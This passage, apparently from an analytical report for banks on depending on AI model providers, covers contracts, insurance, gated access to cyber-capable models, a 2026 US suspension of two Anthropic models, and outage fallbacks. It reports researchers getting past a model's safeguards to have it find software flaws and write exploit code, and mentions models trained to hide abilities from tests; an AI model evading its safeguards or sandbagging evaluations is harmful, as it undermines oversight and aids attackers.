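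Anthropic has its own reasons to make a deal. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use. Many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing. It has increasingly offered discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel.

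The bank has the most bargaining power just before it signs such a contract. If it commits to spending £5 million a year for three years in return for a 15% discount, it saves about £880,000 a year, but it still owes £10 million if it leaves after the first year. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, any unpaid minimum is due immediately unless the customer ends the contract for cause. Before signing, the bank should insist that its commitment lapses if the provider retires the model without an acceptable successor or can no longer lawfully supply it.

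Regulation helps smaller customers most. If DORA obliges every EU bank to have certain audit and exit terms for critical functions, a provider can't dismiss those terms as one customer's demand. It has to offer them or give up that work throughout the EU. Large cloud companies already have standard addenda for financial firms.

A bank may also get better terms from the software vendor that stands between it and the provider. Shopifreaks' *Businesses demand shorter SaaS contracts and AI performance guarantees* (2026) describes customers winning shorter contracts and negotiating the right to opt out if a vendor's AI performs badly. The diesel engine maker Cummins asked for provisions to reassess its AI applications every 90 days. By September, software and cloud companies including Workday, Amazon and Microsoft were offering new discounts, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount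 AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*. But a vendor can't reliably promise six months' notice of a model change if its provider gives it only 60 days. The bank should ask to see what the vendor's contract with the provider guarantees.

### When the customer is a government

Most customers accept a provider's restrictions on use, but in 2026 the US government proposed contract terms that would let it use the AI it buys for any lawful purpose, including war. In late June, HSF Kramer described the terms as still a proposal that could take effect by early autumn. Anthropic had sought to rule out fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in the dispute over those limits.

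The argument for the government's terms is that elected governments answer to voters and courts for how they use force, and a company's managers don't. Commanders also can't rely on a tool when planning an operation if its maker might object halfway through.

Supporters of restrictions argue that the provider knows where its model is unreliable, and that the law may not yet cover what the model makes possible. Officials who once had time to read only a few suspects' messages could analyse those of a whole city, under laws that were not written with this in mind. The two sides disagree mainly about who decides in such cases. Under the proposed terms, the government's own lawyers would decide, at least until a court ruled.

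In principle, the two sides could compromise by agreeing on a short list of excluded uses before signing, with the provider giving up the right to suspend service during a dispute about them. That would address the worry about interrupted operations, but the government would still have to accept limits beyond those in the law, and the proposal is meant to avoid such limits.

Other public bodies have much less bargaining power. US agencies can already buy on adapted terms, such as the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offered through the reseller Carahsoft, but a British town council will usually have to accept the same terms as any other small customer.

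### What insurance adds

Insurance can pay for some losses that a provider won't, but the bank shouldn't assume that its existing policies cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the bank should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether it covers losses caused by a model's wrong answer.

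Cyber insurance may cover income lost when a supplier's systems fail. Such policies usually have a waiting period and a deductible, the first part of the loss, which the customer bears. With a deductible of £250,000, the bank in the invented example would recover at most £47,600. The policy might pay nothing if the provider had chosen to withdraw the model, because no system had failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that this cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, and expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of that.

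Some insurers offer specialist cover for AI that performs badly. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that do worse than expected. Before pricing such a policy, an insurer has to establish how well the system should be expected to perform, so it will want to assess it.

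The bank's acceptance tests and logs can give the insurer a measured starting point. The tests might show that the fraud assistant missed four of 1,000 scams, and the log might show which version and instructions the desk used. The insurer could then agree to pay if the miss rate later rises above, say, 1%.

Insurers, like providers, have difficulty covering losses that affect many customers at once. They can pay one bank's claim from the premiums of a thousand others, but not if all of them use the same model and claim together. An insurer may therefore limit its total payments for the failure of any one provider, and the bank should check for such a limit before relying on the cover.

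## Who decides which organisations may use the strongest models?

Providers offer some of the strongest models only to customers they have approved, so a bank that is willing to pay may still be unable to use them. In 2026 the US government began to influence which customers are approved, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from customers who were already paying for it.

Gated access means releasing a model only to customers that a provider or a government has approved. So far it has mattered most to banks' security teams, who want to find flaws in their own software before criminals do. Banks' fraud teams can do their work with generally available models, but a government can withdraw those too.

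### Customers chosen by the provider

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and judged it too dangerous to release to the public, because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and ways to exploit them. (Some later accounts mistakenly call this model Mythos 5, which came out in June.) Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

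Anthropic's eleven named launch partners were the cloud companies AWS, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as well as Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It seems to have favoured organisations whose software many others depend on. A medium-sized bank would rank low by that standard because nobody else runs its payment software, even though that software would be an attractive target for thieves.

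The partners soon found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's requirements.

OpenAI lets more organisations apply than Anthropic does. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a security model for defenders, two weeks after the general release of GPT-5.5. Its wider programme, Daybreak, combines such models with a programming agent that helps customers find and fix flaws. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's scheme but still carefully gated. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense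 Window Narrows* (2026) added two levels of access and a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's reason, much like Anthropic's, was that defenders have less and less time to prepare.

When deciding whether to approve an applicant, OpenAI considers its identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cyber security more widely. A bank can prepare by naming the staff who will use the model and the systems they will scan. But OpenAI gives no thresholds for these factors, so the bank can't tell in advance whether it will qualify, and a small bank may struggle to show that its work would protect anyone else. Once approved, the bank must also make sure its software includes the programme's setting in requests to GPT-6.1 Terra. If a request omits the setting, the model applies its standard safeguards, and the bank's security team could mistake the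 resulting refusals for a limit of the model.

A provider may also refuse a customer for commercial reasons. OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models directly to Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, after SpaceX bought the company, and proposed 12 November 2026 as the end date. SpaceX develops its own AI models, so OpenAI would have been supplying a competitor. Companies can generally choose their customers, within the limits of competition law. A bank whose programmers use such an editor may have to change its tools, even though it has no part in the takeover and no contract with the model's provider. When it buys software built on an outside model, it should ask what would happen to the supply of the model if the vendor were sold.

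### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US government barring every foreign national from both models. The ban covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department allowed 90 minutes, which would have run out at 11:51pm in London.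 Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models running.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The general public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
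| 26 June | Government approves a limited return of Mythos 5 | No customers | Some US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Users worldwide through Anthropic, with cloud platforms to follow | Some US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

A bank that bought Fable 5 directly from Anthropic lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. A bank that used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore access through those providers "as quickly as possible".

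Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon had little reason to be hostile to Anthropic, since it sells Claude through Bedrock and belonged to Glasswing.

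The government had some reason to act quickly, since it could later lift a suspension but couldn't undo a successful attack on a power grid. Mythos and Fable are the same model underneath, so only the safeguards stop a member of the public from using Mythos's abilities through Fable. An official who hears that someone has got past them can't tell within hours how many more of those abilities the method might unlock.

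Anthropic objected that the report showed nothing dangerous. The company tested older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. It reported that they could find the same flaws and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had warned at launch that no safeguards were likely to be perfect, and it argued that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic was testing its own product with its sales at stake, but anyone with the report could repeat such tests, and by naming the models it made a more specific claim than the government had made in public.

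The ban was also badly matched to the risk. It restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could have used Fable 5 but a Canadian nurse could not. Foreigners could still use a Chinese model that, on Anthropic's evidence, could find the same flaws.

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so Fable 5 was slightly less useful to programmers when it returned in July than it had been before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to help with the tests, and computing power. It also agreed to share its threat intelligence with the government before publishing it.

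Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting a common scale for judging such bypasses. It scores how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon method would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would give the government and the company specific criteria to argue over, and customers could better predict when a reported bypass might lead to them losing access to the model.

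### The legal basis and its critics

The government didn't publish its letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the government most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. American export law can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain why the ban applied there.

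The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. The letter to Anthropic covered nearly everyone in the world. Just Security calls this breadth unprecedented and notes that the government explained neither the threat nor why it had singled out one company. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The government could have answered that suspicion by publishing its reasons. HSF Kramer also cites a Politico report from 18 June that the restrictions might be illegal.

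Anthropic negotiated rather than test that question in court, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating. That may be good advice for a provider, which can offer officials early access and a new classifier, but its customers have little to offer and no place in the negotiations.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in June to challenge the directive. The legal technology company, which has offices in Canada, alleged that its business suffered significantly when its Canadian teams lost access. The government lifted the controls within a week of the first reports of the suit, which probably weakened any request for an order restoring access. American courts usually decline to rule on a dispute that has ended, but they make exceptions when the same thing could easily happen again, as Legion could reasonably argue here.

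Customers may have to know more about their own staff if a similar ban is imposed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect nationality data. With nationality checks, a New York bank could keep its American analysts working during a ban, but a London bank would gain almost nothing because nearly all its analysts are foreign nationals under American law. Both banks would also have to find out whether the ban applies when software sends the request and a foreign analyst only reads the answer.

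### An order that licenses nobody

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary way for the government to examine new models. The order directs officials to design a secret test of how good a model is at cyber attack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model passes the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

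A developer that takes part can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and give them early access so that they can protect themselves and critical infrastructure. Because this access comes after the government's, ordinary customers may wait considerably longer than a month after the government first sees a model. The order also directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

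The order states that nothing in the section on new models authorises mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A bank that failed to get onto the list couldn't use the order to demand reasons or an appeal.

The June suspension made the arrangement look less voluntary. HSF Kramer points out that a developer takes a significant risk by not taking part when the government can impose export controls at the last minute. Taking part does not remove that risk, since Anthropic had given the government an early look at Fable 5 and still received the letter three days after launch.

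Later in June, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations. OpenAI could in theory have refused. In July, citing two unnamed people, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases.

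The denial and the report can both be accurate. The official was talking about whether a company may release a model, while CNBC's sources were talking about who gets it first, which the executive order describes as a joint decision. But the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already used the word "approve", which the White House official avoided. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said on the day the controls ended that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, which suggests that it did not regard the decision as entirely its own.

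### The trusted partner list

The administration finished the framework by its deadline in early August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials wouldn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would keep the models in highly secure environments, log who used them, and involve officials from several parts of the administration in each review. These are sensible precautions for a model that could help an attacker, but a bank can't learn from them how to qualify for early access.

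OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting on the framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Uninvited companies knew even less. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry that developers may not volunteer for a review they know almost nothing about.

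By September, membership of the list was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies didn't know how to get in, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could use them to train a model to hide its abilities, but that doesn't justify keeping the entry rules for customers secret. Telling a bank that it needs, for example, two years of clean security audits would not make it more dangerous.

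On 29 September the president and six companies signed a separate, non-binding accord on advanced AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord set no firm deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A committee of each company's board will review whether the company is keeping to the accord.

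The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that the accord has no clear consequences for a company that breaks it. The new audits may produce useful evidence about providers, but none of the reported commitments covers customers' access to models. As of early December 2026, the strongest models on general sale need no government licence, but the government can still help choose who gets new ones early.

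### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon restricted buyers rather than the seller. Anthropic sought limits on military use of Claude, and the government refused to accept any. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep a supplier's products out of military contracts.

Courts have reached conflicting conclusions about two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation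 Upheld*, 2026).

Anthropic's victory in California does not free contractors from the designation that survived, because the rulings concern different laws. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to every provider that hosts and updates its own model, since each can influence it. A military customer that shared this concern would want a copy of the model on its own machines, whichever company had made it.

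The government's conduct fits poorly with the finding. While the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a risk, other parts of the government were testing Mythos Preview and negotiating for earlier access to its successors. Examining a model is safer than relying on it in a weapon, as officials might reply, but they also wanted Anthropic's help in protecting critical infrastructure.

Contractors mainly need to know how much of their work the designation covers. Anthropic has argued that it covers only the use of Claude in work under Pentagon contracts. Suppose an aircraft-parts maker has 1,000 employees who use Claude, 80 of whom work on military orders. If Anthropic is right, the company has to move those 80 to another model. If officials insist on a wider ban, it has to move all 1,000 or give up the orders. The company should ask the contracting officer to state the scope in writing before it chooses.

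The 80 may also use Claude without knowing it. Microsoft has added Anthropic's models to Copilot, and a subcontractor might use Claude to write software that is included in the finished part. The manufacturer would need to check its software settings, question its subcontractors and keep separate logs for military work. Otherwise, even if it followed the rules, it may be unable to prove it.

### Is gating worth its costs?

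Gating can protect people by giving defenders time. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the organisations with access fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each week. After four weeks 410 are left, after eight weeks 168, and after twelve weeks 69. The organisations fix 590 flaws in the first four weeks but only 99 in the last four. A short delay before general release therefore brings most of the benefit, while the disadvantage to everyone kept waiting keeps growing.

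Organisations without access to the strongest models still benefit when others use them to fix shared software. If Glasswing partners repair the Linux operating system, every bank that runs Linux can install the repair, and should do so quickly, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong. But nobody else will scan software a bank wrote for itself, so its security team needs either the model or help from a company that has it. This is one reason to give community banks and local utilities access, even though few other organisations depend on their code.

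The protection from restricting access also lasts only until someone outside the approved group has a similar model. The White House framework covers closed models that developers choose to submit. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly doesn't restrict open models after their release, and quotes a source who said that developers cooperate to stay in the government's good graces and "China doesn't care about that." If a freely available model can do the same things, the restrictions mostly hold back people who follow the rules. Restrictions make sense for rare abilities, and the government should relax them as those abilities spread.

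| Decision | Who makes it | What an organisation knows in advance | What it can do if it loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to Glasswing | Anthropic, coordinating with the US government | That it should protect important software and meet Anthropic's requirements | Ask Anthropic, or look for another model |
| Admission to Daybreak | OpenAI | The factors OpenAI considers, but not the thresholds | Improve its application, or look for another model |
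| Trusted partner status | US government and the developer | The list's general purpose | Lobby, since the order gives it no rights |
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Almost nothing | Sue, as Legion did, or wait |
| Supply-chain designation | Pentagon | That the provider is in a public dispute | Change models for the affected work |

Secrecy makes the burdens less fair. Unlike a large technology company, a credit union can't send someone to a White House meeting. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that groups on the left and the right want the government to publish the framework, and that few open-source developers had seen it. A small developer can't design a model to meet rules it hasn't read. Customers who get a model months before their competitors may also gain commercially, even if officials approved their access only to improve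 security.

Unpredictability hurts large and small customers alike. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the main lesson of the suspension was that the US government has no set process for approving frontier models. A bank can plan for a 30-day review much more easily than for one that could begin without warning or explanation and last three days or three months.

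Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It also wants the same rules to apply to its competitors, which would suit it commercially, but the proposal is still sound. A law could allow an emergency suspension of a few days, then require officials to give written reasons and let an independent judge review them, in private if necessary. It could also let existing critical operations keep using a restricted version of the model during the review. The government could still act within 90 minutes, and customers would know roughly how long they might have to wait.

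Foreign customers would need more than that, because they can't vote for the government that makes the decision. HSF Kramer says the suspension raises real concerns about whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American. In August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the EU declined to comment and that Britain didn't respond.

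The British government then learned that its own testers might have to wait. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House wanted American officials to examine new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the British institute did, "because they're American companies". This is a mild restriction if the American review takes a few days. If it delays British testing until after a model's release, British banks and their supervisors have to rely on the judgement of a foreign government that may not tell them what it found.

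For now, most foreign companies have strong reasons to keep buying American models, since they are the best on general sale. A British bank can reasonably use Fable 5.2 for its fraud desk. But it should treat a sudden American ban as a realistic scenario in its resilience tests, and the same ban might cover a backup from another American provider.

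## How can an organisation keep working if its model becomes unavailable?

Models rarely become unavailable because of a government ban like the one in June 2026. Most interruptions last minutes or hours, and a bank's fraud desk can usually wait for them to end. A fallback that works for a short interruption may be useless in a long one, so the bank has to plan for each separately.

### Four kinds of loss

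In an outage, the model is unavailable for some hours and then returns unchanged. If the fraud desk's model failed for 90 minutes during a working day, about 430 payments would arrive in that time. The 60 analysts could clear 216 of them without the model's drafts, and would need just under three hours to catch up once it returned. The bank doesn't need a second model to handle an outage like this, provided its analysts can still read a case unaided.

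In a withdrawal, someone switches the model off for weeks, and customers don't know when it will return. In the June suspension, direct customers lost access to Fable 5 for 12 working days. The desk's backlog would have grown by 992 payments a day to almost 12,000, so another model would have had to take over.

A planned retirement is permanent, but its date is known in advance. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes moving live commercial products from one model to another, puts the replacement cycle at roughly 12 months. The bank has enough time if it starts testing a successor as soon as one goes on sale, instead of waiting for the 60 days' notice.

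In a permanent loss, the bank loses the provider and all of its models, including older and newer ones. This can happen if the provider fails, refuses the bank as a customer or can no longer lawfully sell to it.

### The outage record

According to OpenAI, its long outage in June 2025 began when a daily update to its servers' operating system restarted a network program, which disconnected many of the machines. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, as did about 25% of requests from customers' own software. Full recovery took almost 13 hours for those customers, and OpenAI closed the incident after 15.4 hours. Its engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the connections, which slowed the recovery.

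A 25% failure rate disrupts an agent much more than the fraud assistant. The assistant makes one request per alert, while the payment agent might need 20 to process an invoice. If failures were random, the assistant would get an answer 98% of the time with up to three attempts. The agent would finish 0.3% of its tasks without retries and 73% with up to three attempts at each request. Real failures cluster on particular servers, so these figures are only a guide. Retries also add load to a service that is already short of capacity.

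Infrastructure also caused most trouble at Microsoft, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which classified 156 severe incidents, recommends more automation and intelligent failover, in which software automatically moves requests away from a failing system.

Claude's availability improved during 2026 from a poor start. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centres, noted that Claude's programming interface had been available for about 99.05% of the 90 days to late April, which means roughly 20 hours of disruption. The institute called this substandard for enterprise services. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% on 10 June, or about 18 hours of disruption, and 99.46% by 26 August, or just under 12 hours. By then it was also reporting 100% for its separate government service.

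The 90 days covered by the August figure include the whole June suspension. A customer that depended on Fable 5 lacked it for about a fifth of that time, so Anthropic evidently doesn't count a withdrawn model as downtime. OpenAI's *Increased Errors in ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the company's published availability combines all customers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's experience may vary.

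A bank should switch models when its own requests fail, for example when more than a fifth of them fail for five minutes, rather than whenever the provider announces a problem. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) recorded only 13 incidents in September, but at least one was open during 16% of the month's hours. Pingoru, which tracks outages for customers, counts incidents of any severity, including many that a fraud desk would never notice. The bank also needs its own measurements because the provider's status page can be unavailable. For about three hours on 14 August, a faulty security certificate kept users from reaching Anthropic's.

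Sometimes the model works but an agent's tools don't. According to Anthropic, a fault at Microsoft on 12 and 13 November stopped Claude from reliably reading mail and calendars in Microsoft 365 for more than 24 hours. A payment agent that has to search a mailbox would have been stuck, and switching to a second model would not have helped.

### The day three services failed together

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages. Claude and Grok went down within minutes of each other at about 6:30am Pacific time, and ChatGPT followed at 7:43am, mid-afternoon in London. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three had problems for 93 minutes.

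That may overstate the damage, because a bank with OpenAI as its backup might have kept working throughout the outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed its first fault, a routing error, after 34 minutes and later had a second period of errors. The reports mention ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, but not the interface that a bank's own software would use.

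Nobody has established a common cause. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it had agreed to rent all the capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. But Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue.

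ITPro also reports that some users suggested people who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others, which is consistent with that explanation but equally consistent with coincidence. If the users were right, a backup can fail because many other customers chose the same one.

### What is a second supplier worth?

Suppose a supplier is up 99.41% of the time, which is between Anthropic's June and August figures. It's down for 0.59% of a 30-day month, or about 4.2 hours. If two such suppliers fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.0059 × 0.0059 of the month, or about 1.5 minutes.

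Now suppose that a fifth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as a data centre that both use. Call the downtime d and the shared fraction c. The time when both are down is then roughly

c × d + ((1 − c) × d)²

The first part is the shared failures, and the second is the chance that separate failures overlap. With d at 0.0059 and c at 0.2, they add up to about 52 minutes of downtime a month, almost all of it from shared failures.

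| Arrangement | Time without any model in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 4.2 hours |
| Two suppliers, nothing shared | 1.5 minutes |
| Two suppliers, a fifth of downtime shared | 52 minutes |
| Three suppliers, a fifth of downtime shared by all | 51 minutes |
| Two suppliers, a tenth of downtime shared | 27 minutes |

Adding a third supplier would reduce downtime by one minute a month, while halving the downtime that suppliers share would reduce it by 25. The bank should therefore care more about which clouds and data centres its suppliers share than about how many suppliers it has. The September failure also makes it hard to believe that the suppliers fail independently. If they did, three suppliers with this uptime would take about 320 years to accumulate even 34 minutes of joint failure. Something probably linked the failures of at least two of them, perhaps only heavy demand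 at a busy hour.

The bank's own systems can also make all its models unavailable at once. If one program decides which model receives each alert, a fault in that program stops alerts from reaching any of them.

Shared suppliers also matter when a model is unavailable for longer. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Elon Musk described Anthropic's deal for SpaceX computing capacity as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX "might need it back at some point". Anthropic has other sources of computing, but a bank that uses its models is unlikely to learn about such a clause from its own contract.

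### Five fallbacks

| Fallback | Cost of keeping it ready | Loss of quality | What the bank must port and retest | When it won't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model through another cloud | A second contract and data review | Very little | Logins, request format and a short test | Withdrawal, retirement or loss of the provider |
| Older model from the same provider | Low | Usually modest | Settings, instructions and the full acceptance test | Many outages, or loss of the provider |
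| Second provider | Moderate, mostly staff time | Depends on the task | Instructions, code, tools and the full acceptance test | A shared failure, or a ban on both providers |
| Open-weight model in-house | High | Often larger on difficult cases | All of the above, plus security and monitoring | A failure of the bank's own systems |
| Manual work | Very high if it must last for weeks | Slower, not necessarily worse | Procedures, staffing and practice | Long losses, unless there are enough staff |

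Using the same model through another cloud works best in an outage. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's direct service failed while Claude on Amazon Bedrock kept running, and a maker of programming tools moved all its traffic there, according to Neural Inverse's *Claude (Anthropic) Outage* (2026). In March, Bedrock was instead the cause of errors in Claude models, while models from other providers were unaffected, according to AssemblyAI's *Increase in error rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026).

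The bank has to check who runs each route, because the names are confusing. According to AI Radar, AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, but Anthropic runs a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS. A bank that buys the Anthropic-run service as a backup for a direct contract with Anthropic may depend on Anthropic's systems for both.

Switching platforms in the middle of a task can also cause errors. During a fault in January, Anthropic told customers not to mix requests between its own service, Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, although each worked on its own (Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026)). It's safer for an agent to restart an interrupted task than to carry a half-finished conversation to another platform. Before the agent restarts a payment task, the payment system must check whether the money has already gone out, or the supplier could be paid twice.

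Having a second cloud provider did not help in the June suspension. AWS revoked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions because Anthropic asked it to, according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Opus 4.8 still worked, according to the same customer notice, so an older model would have kept customers running. But an older model often fails in the same outage as the new one. On 24 August, Anthropic investigated errors in Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 during an incident of nearly three hours. A bank could sensibly keep both a second cloud provider and an older model, since they're cheap and protect against different failures. It would have to replace the older model regularly, because Anthropic is likely to retire it first.

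A second provider protects the bank against more kinds of loss, but takes more work. If the fraud desk sends the second provider 100 of its 2,000 daily alerts at the same 10p each, the fees come to £3,650 a year. Engineers and testers will cost far more. The live alerts are still worth sending because they show that the logins work and that the answers haven't become worse. The bank should also get the second provider to guarantee capacity for all 2,000 alerts, because other customers may switch to it at the same time.

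Running an open-weight model in-house protects the bank against a provider's decisions, since nobody outside can switch off the bank's copy. But if a suitable server costs £20 an hour to rent, keeping it on standby all year costs about £175,000, more than twice the desk's £73,000 bill for its main model. The bank could rent the server only when needed, but might find none available during a large outage.

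The bank would also take over the kind of work that went wrong at OpenAI in June 2025. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open models and found that the main difficulties came from the surrounding software, configuration and deployment, not from flaws in the models. These reports can't show how often self-run models fail, but they suggest that a bank needs experienced engineers on call before it relies on such a model.

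Manual work is the only fallback that needs no model. To handle every alert without drafts, the desk would need about 59 more analysts, who would cost £2.7 million a year at £45,000 each. A more realistic plan is for the existing analysts to handle the largest payments first and for the bank to release payments below a set limit after simpler checks. That will let some scams through, so senior managers should set the limit before an outage rather than leave it to whoever is on duty.

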